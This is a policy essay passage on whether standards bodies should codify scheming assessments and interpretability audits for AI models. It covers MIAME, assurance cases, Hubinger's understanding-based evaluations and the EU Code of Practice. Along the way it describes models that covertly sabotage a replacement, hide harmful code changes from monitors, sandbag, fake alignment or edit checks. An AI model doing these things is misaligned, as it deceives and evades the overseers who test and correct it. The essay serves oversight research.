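NIST wants standards to be neutral between technical solutions and to focus on outcomes rather than prescribe how to achieve them. A standard that required a particular interpretability technique would do the opposite. Auditors would buy tools for that technique and train staff to use it, and a researcher with a better one would have to persuade a committee as well as other researchers.

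Mueller and Yoo note that detailed technical specifications are more likely to become obsolete. Their example is the use of computing thresholds in AI legislation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. A California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models above 10²⁶. A few months after the governor vetoed the bill, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computing power, and commentators said that the bill's threshold would have been out of date before it took effect. Mueller and Yoo think standards bodies can adapt faster than legislatures. But even the first edition of an ISO/IEC standard can stay unchanged for five years.

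They also discuss ISO's own attempt to standardise a young technology. In the 1980s, with the support of many governments, ISO planned a complete architecture for computer networks, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). It proved too complex to be practical. A rival body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), judged proposals by working implementations before approving them, and its protocols became the basis of the internet.

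Mueller and Yoo conclude from this case that it's hard to write a good standard before seeing what works. The case is weaker evidence that an early standard shuts out better approaches, because the better approach won and the effort wasted was mainly that of ISO and its supporters.

Flawed scheming assessments might be harder to correct, however. Network engineers could see whether two computers exchanged data, but a poor test for scheming can go unnoticed for years because the models that fool it look exactly like safe ones. Companies could also ignore OSI, whereas a European provider that ignores a harmonised standard loses the presumption of conformity, so it may prefer a mediocre test that gives legal certainty to a better one that doesn't. The worry about locking in one approach is therefore most serious for harmonised standards.

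### The work would take up scarce committee time

Few people know enough about scheming assessments to write a standard on them, and many of them are doing the research that the standard would need. If they spend three years negotiating text, they have less time to find out whether the tests work. Other projects could suffer too, such as agreeing on terminology, including a shared definition of red-teaming. NIST expected agreed terminology to bring quick and wide benefits because so many other standards and policies depend on it.

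The burden would also fall unevenly. Mueller and Yoo describe large companies that employ specialists to follow every proposal in a standards body and submit detailed ones of their own. A university group or a charity may have one person who can attend some of the meetings. Each new project leaves that person less time for the others, and the companies' share of the work grows. This is a drawback when the project is a test used to decide whether those companies' models are safe.

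Still, the argument assumes that the experts would otherwise do something more useful. An interpretability researcher who stays away from a committee on hidden goals will not necessarily join one on documentation. And if the committee pauses its project while several laboratories run the same test, it spends some of its time on the research that advocates of waiting want.

### Industry's interest in waiting

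Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives of large US companies, commented on a draft of NIST's plan in May 2024. It supported prioritizing topics with a scientific basis and wrote that standards bodies "should not get ahead of the science of AI technologies". It described its members as among the world's largest developers and deployers of AI, so they are among the companies that would have to run any required test and would be affected by the results.

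Business Roundtable also differs from NIST in its reason, which is to "preserve the capacity for innovation", while NIST worries that a premature standard won't work. These reasons can conflict, because a test that works well might still delay a product. A company that cares mainly about speed would have reason to call such a test premature even after researchers had validated it.

The association did not ask for all standards to be delayed. It called the timely creation of standards essential because AI is developing so fast, and said that standards give companies certainty. It also wanted industry to keep the lead in writing them. Industry was well represented among those who commented on the draft. NIST lists submitters including OpenAI, Microsoft and several trade associations, along with groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Control AI.

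The first two arguments above do not depend on who makes them, so they can be good even when they come from a party with a stake in the outcome. That stake matters more when someone has to decide whether the science is ready.

### What "ready" would mean, and who would decide

People who say "not until the science is ready" should explain how to tell when it is. NIST offers only a partial answer. Three of its four criteria for sorting topics into tiers concern need, global involvement and timing, so a topic's tier reflects more than scientific maturity. The fourth allows topics whose scientific basis researchers can still improve, which could include almost any topic. NIST acknowledges that it applied the criteria qualitatively. It expects that readiness may need to be reassessed over time and would welcome more rigorous ways to judge it.

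The plan sets no date for such a reassessment and specifies no result that would trigger one. This is a serious gap for alignment methods because models change quickly, and a test validated on one generation may need validating again on the next. If "ready" means that experts have stopped finding problems, a committee could wait forever. A more useful definition would apply to one method and one use, and would state the minimum level of agreement between laboratories and the minimum number of known cases the test must catch.

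The national bodies in ISO and IEC can vote to approve a scheming assessment even if NIST considers it premature, and they may be in a hurry to do so. A 2024 report by Rosamund Powell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, cited by Mueller and Yoo, found that many standards bodies that usually prefer mature technology were "facing pressure to standardize now" on AI security. Some participants suggested replacing consensus with majority voting to speed up the process. That would make it easier to publish a standard over the objections of the few members who understand a test's weaknesses.

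In the United States, AI developers may gain a larger say in safety and security standards. The White House has set up a task force to carry out an accord on superintelligence with six leading AI developers. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that, under the plan, the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for these standards. The companies whose models would face a scheming assessment could then help decide whether the assessment was ready. They would have the expertise, but also a reason to keep finding it immature or to declare a lenient version mature. Setting the criteria for readiness before seeing the results would make either harder.

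### Whether the arguments apply to informative text

The four arguments are much stronger against requirements than against text that only informs. Nobody can claim conformity with a Technical Report, so if one describes the office scenario, inconsistent results do not produce unfair certificates. Those results may even help the committee learn which details of the procedure matter. A report can also describe several rival methods and their known failures, which makes it less likely to entrench one approach. An annex with a single complete procedure is riskier, since readers may treat it as the default.

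The argument about authority still applies to informative text, because a customer who hears that a developer "followed the ISO/IEC method" may not ask what kind of document it came from. How much this matters depends on how companies and regulators use such documents. The argument about committee time also mostly applies, because someone still has to write the text, and a Technical Report needs as many participating countries as a standard does.

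NIST's warning extends to tools that accompany standards, including implementation guidance and benchmarks, but it does not ask committees to stay silent until the science is finished. NIST counts guidelines, and informative documents such as technical reports, as part of the groundwork from which a standard can later develop. Its own draft on automated benchmarks, which offers preliminary advice, is an example. A committee could likewise refuse to require a scheming assessment and still publish a Technical Report on the versions that laboratories have tried.

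## The case for publishing provisional guidance now

AI companies and outside auditors already run scheming assessments and interpretability audits. Without a common document, each team decides what to do and how much to report. Supporters of provisional guidance argue that this slows the science that opponents are waiting for. When two teams examine the same model and disagree, a third can find out why only if both have recorded what they did. Supporters therefore see early guidance as part of how a method becomes ready for a standard.

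Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) make this case for interpretability at length in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They think the field was right to start out free-form, but that researchers now have enough experience to start agreeing on how to run and report experiments. They propose a way to develop rules rather than a finished set of them, and they expect professional auditors and regulators to draw on the results. Six of the seven authors have ties to Martian, an AI company that does interpretability research.

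### Continuous review and minimal guidelines

Suppose a researcher repeats a published experiment with different prompts and finds an effect half the size. The finding is too minor for a paper, so she only mentions it in a chat group, and an auditor who reads the original paper a year later never hears of it. Lan and colleagues want a public platform for such results, including failed replications, criticisms and unfinished work, which other researchers could comment on or continue at any time. This "continuous reviewing" would complement peer review, which usually ends when a paper is published.

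Guidelines would develop through discussion on the platform. Someone might propose that every audit of a certain kind include a particular test, and link to the experiments that support it. Others could post evidence against the proposal, and a professional auditor could read both sides before adopting it. Each guideline would set only a minimum and need a justification, and the community should remove any that prove arbitrary. The pages would stay open to revision, as Wikipedia articles do.

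The proposal also includes a system for tracing claims to their evidence. Each claim would link to the specific graph, experiment or assumption that supports it, rather than to a whole paper as in an ordinary citation. If somebody later refuted the assumption, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert everyone who follows it. AI agents would do much of the tracing, and people would check their work. A standards committee could use these links to decide when to reopen a document. If an annex recommended a test because of three experiments, and two of them failed to replicate, the system would alert the committee immediately.

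The platform has no users yet. Lan and colleagues also leave open who would govern the guidelines, how anyone would enforce them, and how to check claims about the largest models, which are too expensive to test exhaustively.

### What a minimal guideline could catch

Lan and colleagues describe an invented audit to show how guidelines would work. In it, researchers claim to have found the parts of a medical model that recognise a possible heart attack from a short description of a patient. They used a technique called activation patching. They gave the model one description with symptoms such as chest pressure, and another with those symptoms replaced. Then they ran the model on the altered description again, copying in one component's activity from the original run. If this made the model more likely to answer "urgent", they concluded that the component helps to recognise heart attacks.

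The auditors repeat part of the experiment and get similar effects. But they notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the answer "urgent". They recalculate the results with the logit difference:

Δℓ = z(urgent) − z(non-urgent)

Here z is the raw score the model gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities. By this measure, several of the components have almost no effect or a negative one.

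A made-up example shows how the two measures can disagree. Before patching, the model gives "urgent" a probability of 10% and "non-urgent" 20%, with the other 70% spread over other words. After patching, the figures are 20%, 40% and 40%. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the logit difference is unchanged because "non-urgent" is still twice as likely. The component has made both answers more likely without changing their odds relative to each other.

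The auditors reject the study's main claim and ask the researchers to repeat the work with a better measure, chosen in advance. A one-sentence guideline to report the logit difference as well as the probability could have exposed the problem much earlier. The case is invented, so it doesn't show how often real studies contain such errors. It is also easier than an audit for hidden goals, because the medical auditors know which two answers to compare, while someone looking for a hidden goal may not know what the goal is.

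### Replies to "too early" and "too fast"

Lan and colleagues respond to the objection that the field is too young for standards by saying they want to start a process of open discussion and revisable drafts. They say early attempts will be imperfect but will show where researchers disagree and what auditors need. If everyone waits, they argue, the research may become "too vast and heterogeneous to organize retroactively".

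This is a good reason to start drafting but a weaker reason to publish a document that companies can cite, because Lan and colleagues also think nobody should rely on an audit system before people have tested and improved it. NIST could agree with that. The remaining dispute is whether the testing should happen before a standards body publishes the text, or afterwards, with a warning on the cover.

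Others object that the field moves so fast that any standard technique will soon be obsolete. Lan and colleagues answer that some general approaches will last, including activation patching and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity). They compare these to good programming habits, which have outlived many software tools. But the paper they cite for activation patching dates from 2022, so the technique has lasted about four years, and the first edition of an ISO/IEC standard can stay unchanged for longer than that. The details may also age faster than the general approach. In the heart attack example, the auditors needed to know which measure to use, and it would not have helped them to know that activation patching is a respected technique.

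Lan and colleagues complain that waiting for the "next editions" of official guidelines is slow. ISO and IEC work mainly through editions, so the proposal suits them poorly unless a committee arranges for a maintenance agency or a database.

It is also hard to define how well steering has to work. Lan and colleagues don't want a universal threshold. They would ask researchers to test steering on tasks that resemble its real use, and would label a claim as largely uncertain if nobody had run such tests. This is sensible in a research guideline, but a "shall" requirement would need a more exact definition of "resemble".

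They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they recommend treating guidelines as one consideration among many when judging a study. Researchers can do that, but a customer may learn only whether a company conforms, so the remedy works less well once a guideline moves from a research platform into a standard.

### The precedent of MIAME

Lan and colleagues base their hopes for guidelines on examples from other fields. These include GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, and High Integrity C++, a set of programming rules for uses such as cars and aircraft. The closest match is MIAME, a set of reporting rules from biology, because scientists wrote it for a young technique whose results they had trouble comparing.

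A microarray is a chip that shows which of thousands of genes are active in a sample. The technique appeared in the early 1990s. About ten years later, scientists began to question how various parameters affected the interpretation of the data and to worry about the lack of comparisons between studies, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, a review on testing drugs for liver damage. In 2001 the Microarray Gene Expression Data Society responded by publishing the Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment.

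NCBI's *GEO and MIAME*, from the US centre that runs one of the main public databases, lists the six most important elements of MIAME. Scientists have to supply the raw data, the processed data behind their conclusions, a description of the samples and conditions, the experimental design, the identity of the genes on the array, and their protocols. MIAME doesn't specify which array to buy or how to analyse the data.

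Journals adopted the rules quickly. In 2002 the society persuaded *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Cell* to require them, and *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?* notes that the whole Nature family required the data to be deposited in a public repository. Other journals were less strict. *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data* (Oliver, 2003), an editorial for a genomics journal, made MIAME compulsory except for studies that used a microarray only to pick out a few genes for deeper analysis, and was more lenient about depositing data. The society was still campaigning for compulsory deposit a year later, when *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories* (Ball, Brazma and colleagues, 2004) called on all scientific journals to require it. *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, 2009) reports that by 2009 most journals required MIAME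 and the main repositories supported it.

Many scientists did not follow the MIAME rules properly. *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* describes an attempt to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 articles that *Nature Genetics* published in 2005 and 2006, several years after the Nature journals made MIAME compulsory. Two teams of analysts worked independently on each table or figure.

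| Result | Articles |
|---|---|
| Reproduced in principle | 2 |
| Reproduced partly or with discrepancies | 6 |
| Not reproduced | 10 |

The analysts failed mainly because the data were unavailable. Most discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of the data or of how the scientists had processed them. *MiMiR*, a paper about a system for sharing microarray data, offers an explanation: databases had room for the information MIAME asks for, but often nobody enforced the rules. Repositories left it to scientists to make their submissions complete, and most data sets had too little detail for others to reuse effectively.

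The exercise included no articles from before 2001, so it can't show whether MIAME helped. It does suggest that MIAME required the right information, since the analysts mostly lacked things that scientists were already supposed to supply. Anyone who wants similar rules for alignment methods should therefore plan for someone to check the reports. Journals could at least refuse to publish a paper, but an AI company can publish its own test results online without anyone's permission.

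MIAME also supports publishing early and revising later. The society, later renamed the FGED Society, says it introduced a simpler spreadsheet format in 2006. MIBBI's catalogue entry, *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment*, describes the 2008 version of the rules as shorter than the first. When new sequencing technology arrived, the society proposed similar rules for it, and NCBI's list now gives file types for both technologies as examples of raw data. The rules on what to report outlasted the dominance of the technique they were written for, which is better evidence against the "too fast" objection than four years of activation patching.

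But MIAME could not establish that microarrays measured gene activity correctly, or that chips from different makers agreed. Other projects worked on measurement quality, and in 2006 a consortium of many laboratories published a thorough analysis of the main platforms. A company could likewise report every detail of a scheming assessment that fails to detect scheming. Alignment researchers have a harder task than biologists, who could check a microarray against other ways of measuring gene activity, because nobody has an independent way to check whether a model is scheming.

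### Whether standards can influence the leading developers

Supporters of early guidance also argue that committees will write AI safety standards, and regulators will probably rely on them, whether or not alignment researchers take part. Agencies such as NIST have limited resources, so they may give a lot of weight to well-researched material that is ready to use. Standards could also direct research towards neglected safety problems, and countries could one day use them to monitor compliance with an international agreement on AI.

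The main difficulty is that standards usually spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else, but rarely change what the leaders do. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because the leaders build the most capable models, in which scheming would do the most harm. A voluntary standard could even slow down the companies responsible enough to follow it and help a careless rival overtake them.

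This is a strong objection to a standard meant to teach the leading developers how to align their models, but a weaker one to reporting rules. However good a developer's scheming assessment is, outsiders can't judge the result unless they know how the test worked. Describing the test also takes far less time than running another one. The leading developers have shown some interest in early guidance. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, calls for advancing best practice and tools in parallel with longer-term standards.

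### Drafts that start outside the committee

People who want guidance soon can begin without a vote in ISO/IEC, for example through the Zero Drafts pilot that NIST announced in March 2025. For each topic, NIST first publishes a concept paper, then a draft that it revises after further rounds of public comment. At the end of July 2026, one of the pilot's two drafts, on testing, was still an outline.

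The other had become a full public draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), with comments due by 16 September. It explains how to document models and datasets for the public. Once the text is final, NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If that committee proposes it and SC 42 accepts it, the usual drafting and voting will follow, in which NIST expects to be "just one voice among many". The first full draft took 16 months and the formal process has not begun, so it is too early to say whether the pilot speeds up standards.

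The two drafts deal with immature subjects in different ways. The documentation draft leaves out the documentation of whole AI systems, which combine a model with other components, because Amironesei and Dunietz found practice there "less mature" and little literature to build on. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the advocacy group wanted NIST to acknowledge the subject's importance and say that later work would focus on it. The July 2026 draft comes close to such a placeholder, with a note that leaves the subject to future work. For the testing draft, NIST planned to put specific methods in an appendix because they are diverse and not yet mature. An unfinished interpretability method could go in such an appendix too.

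Evaluators have also begun to write standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent organisations that test AI systems, has one for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the network's launch, lists speakers from research organisations including METR, RAND and SecureBio, and a former acting director of NIST's AI centre. A group like this can agree faster than dozens of countries, and its members know from experience how tests go wrong. But they have an interest in the outcome, since a standard could make their own methods the norm. If such a standard proves useful, ISO/IEC could adopt it as a PAS by a simple majority.

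*STREAM (ChemBio)* is narrower and covers how AI companies should report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Like MIAME, it sets out what to disclose about a test and leaves the choice of test open.

### What an annex on interpretability could contain

An informative annex could take most of its content from the reporting items Lan and colleagues suggest. The table applies them, with invented entries, to the earlier example of an auditor who suspects that a model tells its graders what they want to hear.

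| What to report | Example | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Does the model change its answers when it can see the grader's preferences? | Whether the conclusion goes further than the question |
| Materials | Model version, prompts, code and random seeds | Whether a second team gets the same result |
| The intervention | Which internal pattern the auditor suppressed, where and how strongly | Whether the second team did the same thing |
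| The measure and threshold | A fall of at least 20 percentage points in flattering answers, fixed before the test | Whether the auditor chose the measure after seeing the results |
| Controls | The same procedure with a random pattern, and on a model with random weights | Whether suppressing any pattern would have had the same effect |
| Failures | Prompts on which suppression changed nothing | Whether the auditor reported only the best cases |

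The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* would add the context of use, such as whether the test represents a typical user or a malicious one. The annex should also specify what auditors may keep secret. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises the Canadian position as maximum transparency with exceptions for details that could help attackers or contaminate later tests. A developer that knew the exact prompts could train its next model to pass, so the auditor could share the prompts with a second laboratory but leave them out of the public report.

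An annex can also give advice on a particular technique without recommending it. For example, it could say that anyone who uses activation patching should try several kinds of altered prompt and report how the results vary. That would help auditors who have already chosen the technique without requiring anyone else to use it. To keep readers from treating the listed techniques as the approved ones, a committee can state that the list is incomplete and put each technique's known failures next to the advice, whereas TS 6254 puts them in a separate annex.

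The evidence supports early reporting rules much more strongly than early guidance that names a preferred method. MIAME and STREAM both leave the choice of method to others, and Lan and colleagues want minimum requirements with flexibility beyond them. Many scientists ignored MIAME's rules when nobody checked, which suggests that an informative annex may be too weak for reporting rules. A committee could make the rules normative for any organisation that claims its audit report follows the standard. An assessor can check whether a report includes the prompts or the controls without deciding whether the audit works.

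The same approach would help with the two laboratories whose differently worded emails led to sabotage in 1 of 200 runs and 30 of 200. If both had to report the wording, a developer could still take its next model to the more lenient laboratory, but its customers could see which email the model had received.

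## The case for requiring evidence without naming a method

Reporting rules show outsiders what a developer did, but a developer can describe a weak test in full and still conform. A stricter standard could also require the developer to argue that its evidence is good enough. The developer would have to state its claim about the model, document how it tested the claim, and report how uncertain the result is. It would be free to choose the method, which could be an interpretability audit, a scheming assessment or something not yet invented.

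This position suits people who think no current method is good enough to be compulsory, but who want companies to give some reason to think a model is safe before releasing it.

### Method, process and performance standards

A method standard specifies how to carry out a test. A process standard specifies how an organisation does its work, and a performance standard specifies the result it must achieve. The clauses below are invented.

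| Kind of standard | Alignment example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The tester shall run the office scenario 200 times with the email in Annex A, and count the runs in which the model sabotages its replacement and denies it. | The test may miss scheming. |
| Process | The provider shall plan its tests for covert sabotage, have a team outside development run them, and record who approved the release. | A provider can follow every step and still release a dangerous model. |
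| Performance | The model shall covertly sabotage its users' work in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. | Somebody still needs a trustworthy way to measure the rate. |

A performance standard seems the natural choice for anyone who wants to leave the method open, but the measurement is difficult. Suppose a laboratory tests the model on 200 tasks and sees no sabotage. The highest sabotage rate *p* that it can't rule out with 95% confidence is the solution of

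(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is about 1.5%, or fifteen times the limit in the table. To get below one in 1,000, the laboratory would need about 3,000 tasks without a single case. Even then, the result would apply only to tasks like the ones in the test, and only if the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

A performance clause on its own would leave each laboratory to decide for itself which methods to accept. A standard can avoid this by adding a process requirement that the developer explain why its way of measuring should be trusted.

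### Assurance cases

Engineers do not yet accept mechanistic explanations as proof of safety for many AI systems, so Bisconti and Galisai conclude that the evidence must come from experiments, statistics and structured arguments. They recommend collecting it in an assurance case, which connects each claim about a system's safety to the tests and data that support it.

For example, a developer might claim that its coding agent will not secretly damage customers' software, and support this as follows (the figures are invented):

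- In 3,000 varied coding tasks, the agent never hid a harmful change.
- The tests would probably have exposed such a habit. The developer trained 20 copies of the model to hide harmful changes, and the tests caught 17 of them.
- A separate monitor checks all code before customers receive it, and it caught 90% of the harmful changes that testers planted.

An assessor can challenge each step. A copy trained to hide changes may be easier to catch than a model that learned to hide them on its own, and the monitor may miss kinds of damage the testers didn't think of. The developer could also run an interpretability audit on the three copies the tests missed. If the audit exposed them, that result would strengthen the case without anyone having to treat the audit as proof.

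Bisconti and Galisai want the case to state the remaining risk, and want developers to update the case when they retrain the model or when the conditions of use change. Developers should decide in advance which changes call for a new evaluation. They might also have to publish a list of the functions they tested and the interactions they have not tested yet.

Assessors can only challenge the logic of an assurance case if they have a common template and vocabulary, and Bisconti and Galisai expect developing these to take time and repeated trials across many products. But a committee can write a template before anyone knows which test for scheming works best.

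It is also hard to decide how much risk to allow. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general AI standards set out processes, families of tests and the structure of the evidence, and that sector standards set the thresholds. They point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. This division works less well for scheming in a general-purpose model, because the same model may write software and answer medical questions, and no single sector is responsible for it. Where nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm, but a scheming model could behave well during the early stages.

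### Repeatable results from a variable model

An assessor also needs to know whether a result would hold up if someone else ran the test. Because a model's outputs vary, Bisconti and Galisai define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation, rather than as identical outputs. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and random seeds and take a baseline measurement. It would then vary the conditions in ways that reflect real use and report how much the result changed. They also suggest requiring confidence intervals and a ready-made environment in which third parties can rerun the test.

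In the office scenario, the property to measure is the rate of sabotage. The routine email led to one case in 200 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 3%. The more alarming email led to 30 cases, which gives an interval from about 10% to 21%. The intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The sabotage rate is not stable when the wording changes, and a developer that measured it with only one email would not have met Bisconti and Galisai's definition.

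A developer could still pick variations that make no difference, such as changing the name of the email's sender. A standard could let the assessor choose some of the variations, or require the developer to justify the ones it chose.

### Requiring developers to understand their models

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed testing whether developers understand their models well enough to explain what sort of model they produced and why their training produced it.

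Hubinger was worried about models that try to deceive their testers. Checking for deception requires outwitting a capable adversary, whereas preventing it through training may not. He feared that a framework based only on behavioural tests might become established, and that passing the tests would then be equated with safety. After that, it could be almost impossible to get companies to put real effort into making their models non-deceptive.

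He was less worried about tests of ability, a view he returned to in his follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). If a model hides its skill at a task, developers can train it directly on that task, which will push it to reveal what it can do. But a model that pretends to be aligned already gives the answers that training rewards, so more of the same training doesn't expose it.

Hubinger argued that a standard based on understanding models should be fairly neutral between methods, partly because the best techniques may change. He wrote that he was "really not asking for a mechanistic-interpretability-based standard". He wanted the standard to require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures and, ideally, to get stricter as models become more capable. He also wanted to combine it with behavioural tests, which he thought useful but insufficient.

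He also admitted that nobody knew how to demonstrate such understanding, and he found problems with the existing candidates:

- Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Researchers replace the activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the behaviour survives. Hubinger objected that a useless explanation, that the entire model matters for every behaviour, would pass. A commenter replied that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was experimenting with a penalty for larger explanations.
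- In an auditing game, investigators use their tools to tell apart models with different hidden properties. Hubinger thought this measured the quality of the tools rather than anyone's understanding of a particular model.
- Developers could predict how a model will behave in new situations. But they might do this by training a similar model and watching it, which requires no understanding. They also can't test the most important case if a model is waiting for a signal that they can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number.

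In later comments, Hubinger added that an evaluation should give guarantees about the worst case rather than the average case, which makes the standard even harder to meet. He also suggested a more modest version requiring companies to explain failures after they happen. If a coding agent edited a check instead of fixing the program, its developer would have to show what in the training led to this. A standards committee could use this version sooner, because an assessor can start from a list of known failures. Hubinger recognised that it would offer little protection against a first failure that nobody could reverse.

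Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a reason to be careful about requiring any one interpretability technique. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compares interpretability to a hidden exam. If developers train a model to do well on an interpretability measure, the measure stops being an independent check. A standard that required a particular measure would give them a strong incentive to do this. He thinks it is too early to require companies to examine their models this way, but he supports requiring them to disclose how they use interpretability before release.

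### The EU's Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) already requires evidence and mostly leaves the method open. It concerns providers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk.

The Code is not a consensus standard. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and no national standards bodies voted on it. The think tank interface explains that formal European standards would have taken too long. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security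 chapter.

The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Yet following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so it lacks the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard brings. Signatories may be able to rely on international standards that address the same subjects, so they could use a future ISO/IEC standard for part of what the Code covers.

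Article 55 of the AI Act requires these providers to evaluate their models under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". For scheming, no such protocols exist. Samwald and colleagues turn the duty into a commitment to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" with methods that suit the model and the risk. Measure 3.2 gives these examples:

- sets of questions and answers, task-based evaluations and benchmarks
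- red-teaming and other adversarial testing
- studies of how much a model helps people do something
- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it
- simulations, and substitute tests for classified subjects

Providers may use other methods, but they must include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Results from any method must be accurate within the test, a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The Code defines reproducibility as consistent results under the same conditions, which is narrower than Bisconti and Galisai's definition. It lists varying the prompts separately, as one way to show that a result is accurate.

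The drafters left so much to the provider because, as one recital states, finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". The recital adds that if providers can show equal or better results by more efficient means, others should consider adopting those means.

In return for this freedom, providers must produce something close to an assurance case. Before release, they must give the EU's AI Office a report with a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and supply at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs. On request, they must also justify their choice of method. If better evaluation methods later cast serious doubt on the original justification, they must update the report.

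The Code is more specific about computer security, where methods are better established. It lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, and a provider that departs from the list must achieve the same objective another way and justify the change. A standard could eventually treat an interpretability audit the same way, as a default that developers can replace with something equally good, but this would first require agreement on what the audit achieves.

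### Deception and interpretability in the Code

Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations". Its example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The suggested remedies include fine-tuning the model, writing better prompts, and giving it more computing power or tools.

These suggested remedies help reveal hidden abilities, but by Hubinger's argument they would do much less to expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. The Code's definition of deception includes evading oversight, so it covers such a model. A provider that follows only the suggestions could therefore miss the kind of deception that matters most in a scheming assessment.

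Outsiders can still use the appendix to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the appendix with the practices of eight AI developers. One entry records that a developer used flexible limits on the length of a model's work in cybersecurity tests.

The word "interpretability" does not appear anywhere in the safety and security chapter. The closest passages are these:

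| Passage in the Code | What it means for an interpretability audit |
|---|---|
| A "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" is a possible source of systemic risk. | Providers have a reason to look into the problem, but no duty to run an audit. |
| Evaluation teams must have adequate access, including to activations "as appropriate". | Auditors may get the data on the network's internal activity that they need, though a provider can argue that access is not appropriate. |
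| "Transparency-increasing techniques" can help to show that a result is accurate. | An audit could count, although the example given is a readable record of the model's reasoning. |

A provider can therefore submit an interpretability audit as evidence, but another can comply without examining its model's internals. Many providers will probably do the latter, because behavioural tests are familiar and none of the evaluation methods named in Measure 3.2 requires access to internals. Leaving the method open does not by itself prevent the dependence on behavioural tests that Hubinger feared.

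Even the results of alignment evaluations may have little effect on the decision to release a model. The Code requires providers to define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, but lets them choose whether those levels also take into account what it tends to do.

### When nobody agrees on the state of the art

A duty to use the state of the art may require nothing in practice if nobody can say what the state of the art is. The Code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and defines best practice as whatever providers accept as working best. A company and its critics could read both definitions and still disagree about whether interpretability audits qualify.

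Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) note in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the AI Act nor the Code explains how to settle such disputes. METR, an experienced evaluator, warns that it does not believe its own *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, is state-of-the-art. The document is only an example with gaps to fill in, but a company that copied it would have no assurance of meeting the state of the art.

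Eder and colleagues want the wider community of experts, rather than providers alone, to determine the state of the art. Under their three proposed criteria, a measure should be technically feasible, its benefits should justify its burden, and outsiders should be able to check the claims about it. In its summary of the memo (2026), The Future Society adds that the AI Office should assess proposed measures, with help from a scientific panel in difficult cases, and keep a register of those that qualify.

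Under these criteria, an interpretability audit that only works with one company's private tools would probably fail, while one that outside teams had reproduced would be more likely to pass. The register would make the duty much clearer. It could also make a method practically compulsory for signatories without a vote by a standards committee, so the dispute over whether methods are ready would move to the AI Office.

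A consensus standard couldn't simply copy the Code's wording, because "at least state-of-the-art" is too vague for the ISO/IEC drafting rules. A committee could instead write requirements such as these:

- The provider shall list the methods it considered and give its reasons for choosing among them.
- The provider shall report how often the chosen method found hidden faults in models built to have them.
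- The provider shall state in advance which findings would make it withdraw its claim that the model is safe enough.

An assessor can verify all of these. Requiring reports of detection rates also makes it harder to choose a weak method unnoticed, although a method that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones.

### Compliance does not show that the risk is acceptable

Some standards explain how to measure a risk without saying how much risk is too much. These standards age better, but the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) says in *Role of Standards* (2024) that the public cannot assume that "compliance with such standards means that risks have been acceptably managed". NTIA thinks separate laws or regulations have to set the limits on acceptable risk, because standards bodies hesitate to settle questions of values and may not be equipped to do so.

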